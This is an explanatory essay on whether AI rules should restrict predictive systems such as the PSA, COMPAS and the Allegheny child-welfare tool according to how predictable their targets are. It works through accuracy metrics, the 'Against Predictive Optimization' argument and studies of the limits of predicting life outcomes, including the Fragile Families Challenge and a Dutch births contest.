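# Should AI rules screen applications by how predictable the target outcome is?

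## What would it mean to screen AI by predictability?

A predictability screen is a rule that permits, restricts or forbids an AI application partly according to how well anyone can predict the outcome its makers say it predicts. Few AI rules work this way. Most sort applications by where people use them and how much harm a mistake could do. The proposal targets systems that score individuals on what they are likely to do or what is likely to happen to them. Employers, courts and public agencies in the United States already use many of these systems.

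Eightfold, for example, sells employers software that compares a candidate's résumé with a job description. Eightfold says the software scores each match from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and lets recruiters view candidates ranked by score. Its users include Microsoft and PayPal, according to Kulp (2026), in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*.

In some American courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial receive scores from the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which estimates the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for courts that adopt the tool, the new-arrest score is based on seven facts, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and recent failures to appear in court. The tool assigns points for each fact and converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6.

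The third system is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Since August 2016, staff who take calls about suspected child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have run it before deciding whether to send an investigator. The tool draws on county records about everyone named in the call, including past child-welfare referrals, court and jail records and the child's birth record, and shows staff a risk score from 1 to 20. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) describes the procedure in detail. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool.

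### From past records to a decision

Developers of such a system begin with past records. For the PSA, the Arnold Foundation assembled 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, and researchers analysed 750,000 of them to find the nine factors that best predicted its outcomes, according to Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*. The developers then choose a target, the recorded outcome that the system will predict, such as a new arrest. Each target has a time horizon, which is the time between the last information used and when the outcome is measured. In Allegheny County the horizon is two years.

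Software then fits a model, a formula that turns the known facts about each past person into an estimate as close as possible to what the records show. The formula can be simple. Allegheny's is a LASSO, a form of regression that drops variables that contribute little, and a clerk could add up the PSA's points by hand. In *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2023) told a group of US senators that predictive AI consists mostly of simple regression.

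Once built, the model turns facts about a new person into a score. Somebody must still pick a cut-off above which the organisation will treat people differently. In Allegheny, a score above 17 for a family with a child aged 16 or under brings up a "High Risk Protocol" notice that recommends an investigation. The screener needs a supervisor's approval to do anything else. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) coined the term predictive optimization for using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They argue that the practice is illegitimate until its developers justify it.

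A prediction is separate from a decision, and the PSA's designers keep the two visibly apart. Each local court system must write its own Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions of release, so the same score could lead to different treatment in two counties. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) treats every algorithmic decision as a combination of beliefs about the person and norms about which errors matter more. Even a correct belief can lead to a useless action. Wang and colleagues describe a student whom a model correctly marks as likely to leave school, but whom extra tutoring will not keep enrolled because the family is moving to another city.

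A second distinction is between the target and the construct, which is what the user cares about and the target stands in for. A judge cares about new crimes, but the PSA's developers had records of new arrests, and police don't catch every offender or patrol every neighbourhood equally. An employer cares about job performance, for which the stand-ins listed by Wang and colleagues include sales figures for sales representatives, a year's retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors. On its public *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, Allegheny County describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the target is a court-ordered removal from the home within two years. Harm and removal overlap, but a child can suffer harm that nobody reports, and a removal happens only if officials act.

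Eightfold's target is harder to identify. The company calls its score a "predicted degree of match". According to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), two applicants who sued the company in January 2026 call it a "likelihood of success" score. They allege that Eightfold compiled consumer reports on them without the disclosures the law requires. Eightfold says the suit has no merit. The wording matters for a predictability screen because an employer can check a forecast of success against what the new hire later does, but has no later event to check a degree of match against unless the company names one.

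Past decisions complicate the target further. Some children in the old records did well because a caseworker stepped in, and a model that ignores this will rate similar children as safe. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) calls this problem decision dependency. Let X be the known facts about a person, Y the recorded outcome, and Y(0) the outcome that person would have had without any intervention. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome of similar people given whatever the agency did for them. A screener who wants to know what will happen if nobody visits the family needs E[Y(0) | X]. Developers can estimate this by training only on cases without intervention, provided that such cases exist for every kind of family and that nothing outside X influenced both the old decisions and the outcomes. The Allegheny tool estimates a third quantity, the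 chance of removal if the county does investigate.

Competent programmers can miss the problem. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write predictive models for child welfare, health care and employment. Without a hint, none of the six earlier models wrote code that handled decision dependency in the child-welfare task, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of their responses. When the prompt stated the target, the assumption and the procedure, the rate across the tasks rose to 99–100%.

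Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using a score for its stated purpose, and validation is the work of gathering that evidence. Validity is broader than predictive accuracy. Zhang and Coston cite a widely used health care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. It predicted costs well for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, want organisations to ask such questions first, while deciding whether to build a tool.

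### What "accurate" can mean

The base rate is the share of people in the group for whom the outcome occurs. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores rank people, regardless of the cut-off used to flag them. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the outcome is an amount, such as a salesperson's first-year sales, analysts usually report R-squared, the share of variation in the outcome that predictions account for on new data. An R-squared of 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 is perfect.

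Suppose an agency scores 10,000 people for an outcome with a base rate of 5%, so 500 will have the outcome and 9,500 will not. The tool has a recall of 70% and clears 70% of the people without the outcome. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the cut-off lies about 0.52 standard deviations from the middle of each curve, so the two middles are about 1.05 standard deviations apart. That distance corresponds to an AUC of about 0.77, according to the conversion table in Salgado (2018), *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*.

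The tool flags 350 of the 500 people who will have the outcome and 2,850 (30%) of the 9,500 who won't. So 350 of the 3,200 people it flags go on to have the outcome, a precision of about 11%. In a group of the same size with a base rate of 40%, the same tool, with the same error rates, flags 2,800 people correctly and 1,800 incorrectly, a precision of about 61%.

| Per 10,000 people | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 40% |
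|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 50 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 35 | 350 | 2,800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 2,985 | 2,850 | 1,800 |
| Precision | 1% | 11% | 61% |
| Correct calls by the tool | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct calls if the agency flags nobody | 99.5% | 95% | 60% |

Cases like the one in the left-hand column occur in practice. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use the PSA, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the data used to build the tool. Cut-offs that suited the original population then lead courts to detain too many people.

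The tool in the middle column is 70% accurate if accuracy means the share of correct calls, 77% if it means AUC, and 11% if it means precision. Specialists also switch between these meanings. Narayanan told the senators that a hospital tool for predicting sepsis had an accuracy of only 63%, a figure that a footnote in the statement identifies as an AUC.

The last row of the table gives a baseline, a simple method to compare a system against. Skill is how much better the system does than a stated baseline. Measured by correct calls, the tool has negative skill at a base rate of 5%, because an agency that flagged nobody would be right 95% of the time. But that agency would find none of the 500 people who have the outcome. The tool finds 350, and the people it flags are about five times as likely to have the outcome as the people it clears (11% against 2%). So the score carries information,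 and a claim of skill means little unless the reader knows both the baseline and the measure. Flagging nobody is also a weak baseline. A tougher one is the decisions staff make now, or a short formula such as the one Narayanan cites, which uses only age and number of prior arrests and matches commercial tools for predicting crime.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the agency raises it until only 5% of the people without the outcome are flagged, precision doubles to about 22%, but recall falls to about 28%, so the tool misses about 360 of the 500 people with the outcome. Whether either setting is acceptable depends on what the agency does with the people it flags. At the original cut-off, an offer of help would reach about eight people who did not need it for each one who did. That may be worth the money, but few people would accept eight needless detentions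 for each justified one.

### Sorting by harm and sorting by predictability

Regulators dealt with predictive systems long before the current AI laws, mostly one sector at a time. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) lists employment, credit, housing and public benefits among these sectors. The EU's AI Act adds tiers based largely on how serious the risk is. Both approaches focus more on where a system operates and what it could do to people than on whether it works. According to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), statements of AI principles, policy proposals and ethics guidelines rarely mention explicitly whether systems work.

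A predictability screen would add a test of whether the stated task can be done. Software that looks for a tumour in a scan and software that forecasts a violent crime are both high-stakes, so a rule based on harm could put them in the same class. A predictability screen could separate them, because the tumour is already there when the scan is taken, whereas the crime may depend on a quarrel that has not yet happened. Wang and colleagues imagine a low-stakes case, in which a travel agency predicts who may soon want a holiday and sends those people advertisements. Nobody would have much reason to object if those predictions were poor, which is why most advocates of a screen would combine it with some measure of severity.

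To apply the test, a regulator has to distinguish a bad tool from a task that no tool could do well. Irreducible error is the error that even the best method would leave when predicting a given target from given information. It sets the predictive ceiling, which is the highest accuracy any method could reach on that task with that information. A tool far below the ceiling needs better engineering. If the ceiling is too low for the decision at hand, better engineering cannot help, though different information, another target or a shorter time horizon might.

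Proposals for a screen take three main forms. The first bans AI for tasks that lawmakers judge impossible. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, calls systems for such tasks "Impossible AI", and the EU's ban on emotion detection at work and in education draws partly on this kind of argument. The second requires developers to show that a system predicts well enough before anyone may act on its scores. The third allows the system on the market but requires developers to disclose how accurate it is.

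Some proposed bans on AI do not depend on predictability. The AI Now Institute's *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* would forbid emotion detection and predictive policing, but also AI for military applications and for oil, gas and coal extraction, where the objection is plainly to the use itself.

A regulator can misjudge predictability in either direction. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the consequences of each error. Wrongly concluding that life outcomes are hard to predict may lead governments to pass up more effective and consistent policies, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict may lead agencies to misdirect public money and harm the people they meant to help.

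Advocates of the screen would apply it to predictions about individuals' futures. It would not cover traffic forecasts, which predict a route's travel time rather than what will happen to a person. Nor would it cover automated essay grading, which imitates the marks human graders gave in the past, or reading a scan for a disease already present. Narayanan also contrasts such predictions with translation, where everything the system needs is in the text. The screen applies regardless of the type of software, because a large language model that reads résumés to forecast job success faces the same unknowns about the applicant's future as a regression formula does.

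## Who has argued for such a screen, and on what grounds?

The case for a predictability screen grew out of criticism of regulators. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst argued that policy debates go wrong because participants assume that AI products work as intended. They sorted known failures into types, one of which covers tasks that no system could perform, and proposed that any debate about an AI product begin by asking whether it works.

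In October 2022, Wang and colleagues posted the first draft of *Against Predictive Optimization*, which asked that question about predictive optimization and reached a much stronger conclusion. Predictive optimization means using machine learning to forecast something about an individual and making a decision about that person based on the forecast. To show what this definition excludes, they compare four ways to choose college students. A fixed rule about test scores involves no machine learning. A model that imitates admissions officers' past choices forecasts nothing, and a model that ranks high schools makes no decisions about individuals. Only a model that forecasts each applicant's first-year grades, so that the college can admit the most promising, fits the definition.

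The authors accept that these boundaries are blurry. Some learned models are as simple as a hand-written rule, and an official may treat a score as one factor among several. The authors answer that the critique applies more strongly the closer a system comes to the definition. That is enough for an academic argument, but legislators would have to specify whether a statute covers a points tally such as the PSA.

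### Eight systems and seven objections

To see how common such systems are, the authors read 387 news reports, academic papers, web pages and descriptions of data-science contests. They found 47 potential examples and chose eight for close study, favouring systems that are widespread, strongly affect people's lives and have enough public documentation to examine. They tested each against seven objections. For each system, the last column of the table gives the number of objections for which the February 2023 draft includes concrete evidence about that system.

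| System | Target | Decision | Objections with concrete evidence (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (courts) | New arrest within two years, or a missed court date | Release before trial, amount of bail | 6 |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | At launch, foster placement or repeat referral within two years | Whether to investigate a family | 6 |
| HireVue (hiring) | Success after joining the firm | Who gets an interview or a job | 3 |
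| EAB Navigate (colleges) | Varies, e.g. graduation within four years | Which students get extra help | 2 |
| Facebook's suicide tool | An assessment that the user is at high risk | Whether to ask for a welfare check | 2 |
| Optum ImpactPro (health care) | Health care costs | Who joins a programme for high-risk patients | 2 |
| Upstart (lending) | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate | 1 |
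| Velogica (life insurance) | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure, and at what price | 0 |

Each objection concerns a step in building or using such a system. An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, because the decision can change the outcome. A judge who sets high bail because of a predicted offence may make that offence more likely. The target may also be a poor measure of what the system is meant to predict, as with ImpactPro, the health care tool that predicted costs instead of needs. The people in the training data often differ from the people the system later scores. Upstart, for example, can learn about repayment only from people who got a loan.

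The authors' next objection, which they call limits to prediction, is that no method can forecast certain social outcomes well. A predictability screen rests on this objection. Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that draws on up to 137 facts about a defendant. Dressel and Farid found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice did about as well as COMPAS, and so did a two-fact formula of the kind described earlier.

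Errors can also fall unevenly on different groups. If two groups have different base rates, no imperfect score can mean the same thing and produce the same error rates in both. In the worked example above, the same error rates gave a much lower precision where the base rate was lower. A developer can equalize precision only by letting the error rates differ, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept.

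People harmed by an error need a way to challenge it, and the paper found no satisfactory one in any of the eight systems. A glitch in the Allegheny tool gave some families wrong scores, and they had no way of knowing. Explanations and appeals take staff time, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. Finally, people adapt to whatever a system measures. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most defendants can guess which answer will help them.

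Wang and colleagues conclude that all seven objections apply to all eight systems. They have concrete evidence for 22 of the 56 combinations of system and objection, meaning that earlier research demonstrated the flaw in that very system. For the other 34 they have partial evidence, meaning that research demonstrated the flaw in a closely related system or that they argue for it themselves. They attribute the gaps to secretive companies and a shortage of research, and outsiders have studied COMPAS and the Allegheny tool far more than the rest. Still, a reader who accepted only concrete evidence would find nearly all the flaws in two systems and a few in most of the others.

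The authors drew their objections from past controversies and picked prominent systems, so the eight cases can't be used to estimate how often the flaws occur among the 47. They base the wider claim on a different argument, that each flaw arises at a step every developer has to take, such as choosing a target or collecting past records. That is a good reason to look for the flaws in a new system, but how serious they are will vary from one system to the next.

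### Who has to prove what

Wang and colleagues get from these flaws to a rule by appealing to legitimacy. They don't adopt a particular theory of what makes the use of power legitimate, and claim only that a decision system must at least achieve what its makers promise, usually accuracy, fairness and efficiency, because the public accepted such systems because of those promises. The seven objections undercut those promises, and Wang and colleagues argue that technical fixes cannot remove them. They would therefore presume that any new system of this kind is illegitimate.

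The proposal leaves room for systems that differ enough from the eight to escape the objections, so the presumption of illegitimacy can be rebutted. At present, campaigners and journalists have to show, system by system, that each one causes harm. Under the proposal, developers and the organisations that use their systems would have to answer each objection first, and could not go ahead without satisfactory answers.

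To make this workable, Wang and colleagues wrote a rubric of 27 questions, with two to five for each objection. They offer it to developers for checking their own plans, and to community groups, researchers and journalists who want to challenge a system. In a blog post about the paper, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, Kapoor and Narayanan justify the higher bar by writing that these applications "overwhelmingly fail to work as promised". That claim is stronger than the table supports, since most of the table's evidence is partial.

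The authors concede that low-stakes uses, like the travel advertisements described earlier, may pass. They want stricter scrutiny when a government makes the decision, when the person has no alternative provider, when the consequences are severe, and when the system imposes burdens such as detention rather than granting opportunities such as a place at graduate school. They also accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms.

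They also name no acceptable level of accuracy, because they think it would differ between applications and most fields have no consensus on it. Two of their examples support this. Researchers studying HireVue's assessments reported AUCs between 0.68 and 0.81 in various industries and stated, without evidence, that anything above 0.60 distinguishes fairly well between good and bad performers. A proposed American formula for allocating donor kidneys, which predicted how many years a transplant would add to a patient's life, had an AUC of 0.68 and was rejected partly because of its low accuracy.

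### Could limited predictability carry a rule alone?

Limited predictability is one of seven objections in the draft, which has concrete evidence of it for only two systems, COMPAS and Upstart. For the Allegheny tool, the draft relies on a study that tried to predict outcomes for a different group of children.

High accuracy would not remove the other objections either. Wang and colleagues imagine a state called West Dakota that abolishes its minimum driving age and instead licenses teenagers according to their predicted risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first. But the model gives worse scores to teenagers in poorer neighbourhoods, families move to richer ones to improve their children's scores, and parents cannot plan to buy a car because nobody knows when a child will qualify. A more accurate model would not solve any of these three problems. ImpactPro is a real example of a model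 that was open to objection even though it predicted its target, cost, accurately.

Low accuracy makes most of the other objections worse, since more errors mean more people wrongly burdened and more appeals to hear. It can also be unfair in itself. Lum and colleagues studied models that predict missed court dates, whose estimates for any one defendant are so uncertain that people with the same true risk can land in very different risk groups. Predictability is therefore a better reason to stop a system than to approve one. Using it to stop a system still requires a threshold, which depends on the stakes.

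Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) reach a similar conclusion through economic modelling in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*. They examine whether an agency should give aid to the individuals with the greatest estimated need or to everyone in the worst-off groups, such as the poorest districts. The group method does better when individual need is hard to predict, but also when budgets are small, data are expensive, average welfare is low or inequality is high, so an agency that looked only at predictability would often choose the wrong method.

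Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue that a prediction used to allocate social goods must be able to serve as a public reason, one that people broadly accept as a plausible basis for action. An accurate score might well fail that test if nobody could explain it.

### The case for prediction and the reply

Wang and colleagues respond directly to two of the earlier defenders of prediction. Johnson and Zhang (2022) compared predictive models with the rules government agencies would otherwise use, such as giving priority to households that have a certain number of children and an income below a set level. Such rules tend to have vague goals and crude categories, agencies rarely test whether the rules work, and a well-organised interest group can get its own category added.

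Wang and colleagues accept much of this but doubt that it favours machine learning. Short formulas that staff can work out by hand are often about as accurate, and agencies could test their existing rules. They point to the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, which went to categories of people such as health workers and the elderly. Prediction played a part, because age is a strong predictor of death from the disease. But the categories also let officials reward health workers for the risks they had taken and let the public understand the order and argue about it, neither of which would have been possible with a ranking by each person's predicted risk of death.

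Kleinberg and colleagues made the more ambitious claim that many policy problems need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, but not how the umbrella affects the weather. Their main example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Patients who die within a year of surgery go through the recovery but get little benefit. They estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk patients would avert 10,512 futile operations a year, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

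Wang and colleagues reply that for each futile operation avoided, nearly four people would lose an operation because of a wrong prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also set one risk threshold for all patients, although some recover faster than others and some would willingly accept the risk. Wang and colleagues concede that their objection is weaker if doctors reallocate only the riskiest 1% of operations. Wang's count also leaves out the roughly 49,000 lower-risk patients who would receive the freed operations. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much those patients gain compared with the people who have to wait, which the 21% precision figure doesn't measure.

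### What the authors have argued since

Wang and colleagues softened their central claim in the journal version, published in 2024. In the 2023 draft's abstract, they wrote that their concerns render predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the journal abstract, they wrote that the concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms". Both phrases appear in the draft, so this is a change of emphasis, but it shifts the focus from whether anyone may use these systems to whether the systems do what their makers promise. Wang and colleagues still demand that developers carry the burden of evidence.

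In the same year, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil*, a book for general readers. They regard generative AI, which produces text and images, as immature and open to misuse but a real advance, and predictive AI as largely unable to do what its sellers promise. They also hypothesize that employers buy hiring software without evidence that it works because they don't care whether it does. Interviews are poor predictors too, and the software saves money and helps in court. If they are right, a rule that only made vendors disclose their accuracy would change little, because buyers would ignore the figures.

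In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) still doubts that the products work. As far as he knows, no vendor of hiring software has let independent auditors test whether its scores predict job performance, although bias audits have become routine. But he now calls the question of which systems anyone should build "somewhat blunt (albeit vitally important)" and wants researchers to spend more effort on designing whole organisations in which people and algorithms share decisions. For now, he thinks predictive tools should support human decision-makers rather than replace them.

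He also looks to cost-benefit analysis for the thresholds that the earlier paper left open. He cites a survey in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, so a defendant would have to pose an extremely high risk of serious crime to justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify such people. With this method, a regulator can derive the required accuracy from the decision's effects on people and need not pick a number in advance.

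The four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* are also on the provisional author list of a much larger working paper, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). In it, Liu, Raji and colleagues propose judging a prediction system like any other policy, by what happens to people after an organisation adopts it. They point out that a system can predict well and still fail to help. In one large trial of a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, caseworkers mostly ignored its advice.

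They also report successes. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested weak or no effects. Dropout is one of the eight applications in the earlier paper, so the Georgia result counts against presuming that all such systems fail. It does not show how much the predictions contributed, because the trial tested the whole advising programme.

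## How predictable are people's lives, and what sets the limit?

A regulator who restricts a system because its target is unpredictable needs evidence about the task itself. One product's failure isn't enough, because a competitor's product might do better. Social scientists get better evidence by giving many teams the same records and target, then measuring how well the best teams predict it.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

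Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran the best-known contest of this kind from March to August 2017 and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000, many of them unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. In later rounds they also questioned teachers and the children, and gave tests at home. The data included 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

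The study had also collected answers at age 15 but had not yet released them. The organisers gave participants six age-15 outcomes for half of the families and asked them to predict the same outcomes for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the main caregiver had taken job training. 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and the organisers scored these predictions on families whose outcomes no participant had seen.

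Salganik and colleagues report a best R-squared of 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. The best scores for the other four outcomes were between 0.03 and 0.06, little better than predicting the average for everyone.

The baseline regression used four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the child's birth, and the same or a similar outcome at age 9. It did only slightly worse than the winning entries and better than many of the others. The teams used a wide range of techniques, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Every team predicted poorly for a few families, often those of children with unusually high or low grades, and combining the entries barely improved the predictions. In a commentary on the results, Garip (2020) concluded that the poor performance was clearly not due to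 any one method.

Low R-squared values need careful reading when the outcome is a rare yes-or-no event. In the teams' training data, the base rate was 6% for eviction, 21% for job loss and 23% for job training, and *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that such differences make the scores hard to compare. In the earlier worked example, where the base rate was 5%, the people flagged by the invented tool were about five times as likely to have the outcome as the people it cleared. Yet a forecast that gave each group its true rate would have an R-squared of only about 0.035. At a base rate of 40%, the same tool with the same error rates would reach about 0.15. So a model that scores 0.05 for eviction could still rank families well enough to help a housing charity decide whom to call first, but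 it could not pick out the particular families who will lose their homes.

The organisers did not claim to know why the predictions were so weak. One of them, Sara McLanahan, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables.

### Two parts of every error

Statistics offers a way to set out these possibilities, and Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, apply it to the Challenge. Let X be the recorded facts about a person and Y the target. Some people have exactly the same X, and any method must give all of them the same prediction. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their average outcome, E[Y | X]. If f(X) is the prediction that a method actually gives, its expected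 squared error has two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first term on the right is irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among people with identical records. The second is learning error, the distance between the prediction and the true average for those people. The two add up exactly because deviations above and below the average cancel out within each group.

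Suppose a group of children share every recorded fact, and their grades at 15 average 2.8 on a four-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A model predicts 3.0 for all of them. The irreducible error is 0.6² = 0.36 and the learning error is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.40. If every group were like this one, and the variance of grades among all children were 0.45, the model would have an R-squared of 1 − 0.40/0.45, or about 0.11. A flawless method would reach 1 − 0.36/0.45 = 0.20, which is the predictive ceiling for this task.

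*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists the choices that affect each part.

| What a developer changes | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Can change | Can change |
| The information about each person | Falls as facts are added | May rise as facts are added |
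| The number of past cases | Stays the same | Falls with more cases |
| The method | Stays the same | Falls with a better method |

The table shows why a promise of "more data" is ambiguous. More past cases help a model estimate the group averages but don't reduce the spread within groups. More facts about each person narrow that spread, but they also multiply the combinations the model has to learn. Even if each of the Challenge's 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and let them interact only in pairs, there would still be 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had outcomes for only 2,121 families.

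Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study to find out where the irreducible error came from. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction, and the main interviewer knew neither the prediction nor the grades.

Some children's lives changed after the last survey the model could use. Bella (the names are pseudonyms) had a happy childhood with two employed parents. Then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and eventually left. Charles's life changed only briefly. He attended an online school, and during the term the survey happened to measure, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His mother then ordered him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

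Other facts existed early enough to use in the prediction, but nobody recorded them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents gave the family an address near a better school. The model predicted an average of 3.04 for Lola, and hers was 3.75. In Hennessey's case, the survey included a question about her relationship with her mother, but the answer options were too coarse. At 9 she chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The model predicted an average of 2.71, and she reported 1.25.

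Explanations people give in interviews after the event are weak evidence of cause, and 40 families are too few to estimate how much of the error comes from each source. Even so, the researchers found no short list of extra questions that would have improved the predictions much, because what mattered differed from child to child. One boy had a wealthy mentor family in another state, and another had a landlord who built him a gym in the basement.

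### Hundreds of outcomes from the same families

Lundberg and colleagues expected low accuracy to be normal, except probably when an earlier measurement of the same outcome already predicts it well or when the time horizon is very short, such as a day. Six outcomes were too few to check this, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study. They used data from birth to age 9 to predict answers at age 15. For each outcome they trained up to 15,160 models, chose the best on one part of the data and scored it on another.

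The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. R-squared was much higher for a few outcomes, reaching 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These things change slowly, so the records at age 9 already contain much of the information needed to predict them. The median was 0.11 for outcomes about a parent alone and 0.02 for outcomes about the child alone.

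Cantrell and colleagues also measured skill, using a regression on the single most strongly related variable as the baseline. Median skill was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R-squared was 0.35, the thousands of models improved on the baseline by only 0.06. Skill was 0.29 for height, but that baseline used only the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9, the two-variable regression matched the best model, so a high skill score may only reflect a poor baseline.

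Developers also have some control over the target. Composite scales, which combine the answers to several questions, had a median R-squared of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. Combining answers cancels out some of the accidents that affect single answers, such as Charles's term in the basement. An employer might find a person's average performance over three years easier to predict than the next quarter's sales.

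The median of 0.03 is not an estimate for any particular AI product. The 484 outcomes are whatever the survey happened to ask about, including whether the home was dark inside. The models used only half of the families because the researchers are keeping the other half for a final check. Cantrell and colleagues ran the same automated procedure on every outcome. A specialist working on one outcome might do better, although the procedure did about as well as the winners on the outcomes that the Challenge also covered.

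The time horizon matters most for a regulator. Six years is much longer than the weeks or months that many social-service tools predict ahead, or the Allegheny tool's two years, and accuracy probably falls as the horizon lengthens. But the test was easier than real use in one respect, because the models were trained on some families and scored on others whose outcomes were recorded at the same time. A tool in use has to predict outcomes for people who come later, when the old patterns may no longer hold.

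### Predicting births in the Netherlands

The American study had rich information on few families, and a Dutch contest tested whether millions of records would improve predictions. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, asked 147 researchers to use data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. Births suit this test because they are easy to define and are recorded with few errors.

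All the participants used a long-running survey in which the outcome was known for 1,382 people. A smaller group also used official registers covering the whole target population of about 6 million people, with details of income, jobs, education, housing and relatives going back to the 1990s.

The organisers scored predictions by F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 1 for perfect predictions and high only when precision and recall are both high. In the table, the F1 for predicting a birth for everyone follows from the base rates, and the other figures come from Sivak and colleagues.

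| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People to learn from | About 4 million | 987 |
| Base rate | 15% | 22% |
| Best model: precision | 55% | 91% |
| Best model: recall | 64% | 66% |
| Best model: F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 of a regression on age, sex, children, partner and education | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 of predicting a birth for everyone | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| F1 of a regression on stated intentions alone | Not available | 0.64 |
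| Simulated ceiling for F1 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The best models scored three times as high as the regression on basic facts, but the regression is a weak baseline. It predicted a birth only when it put the chance above 50%, whereas several teams tuned their cut-offs to raise their F1. Predicting a birth for everyone would have scored higher than the regression. A tougher baseline, which used only the survey's question about whether and when people intended to have a child, had an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted survey models did better.

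The survey scored higher than the registers partly because its base rate was higher, which raises F1. When the organisers made the base rates equal, the best survey model's score fell to 0.63, close to the registers' 0.59. The survey's test group had only 395 people, so that difference could be chance. But on those same people, the register model's predictions were clearly further from the truth. Data from about a thousand people who had answered questions about their plans predicted the outcome at least as well as official records on 4 million.

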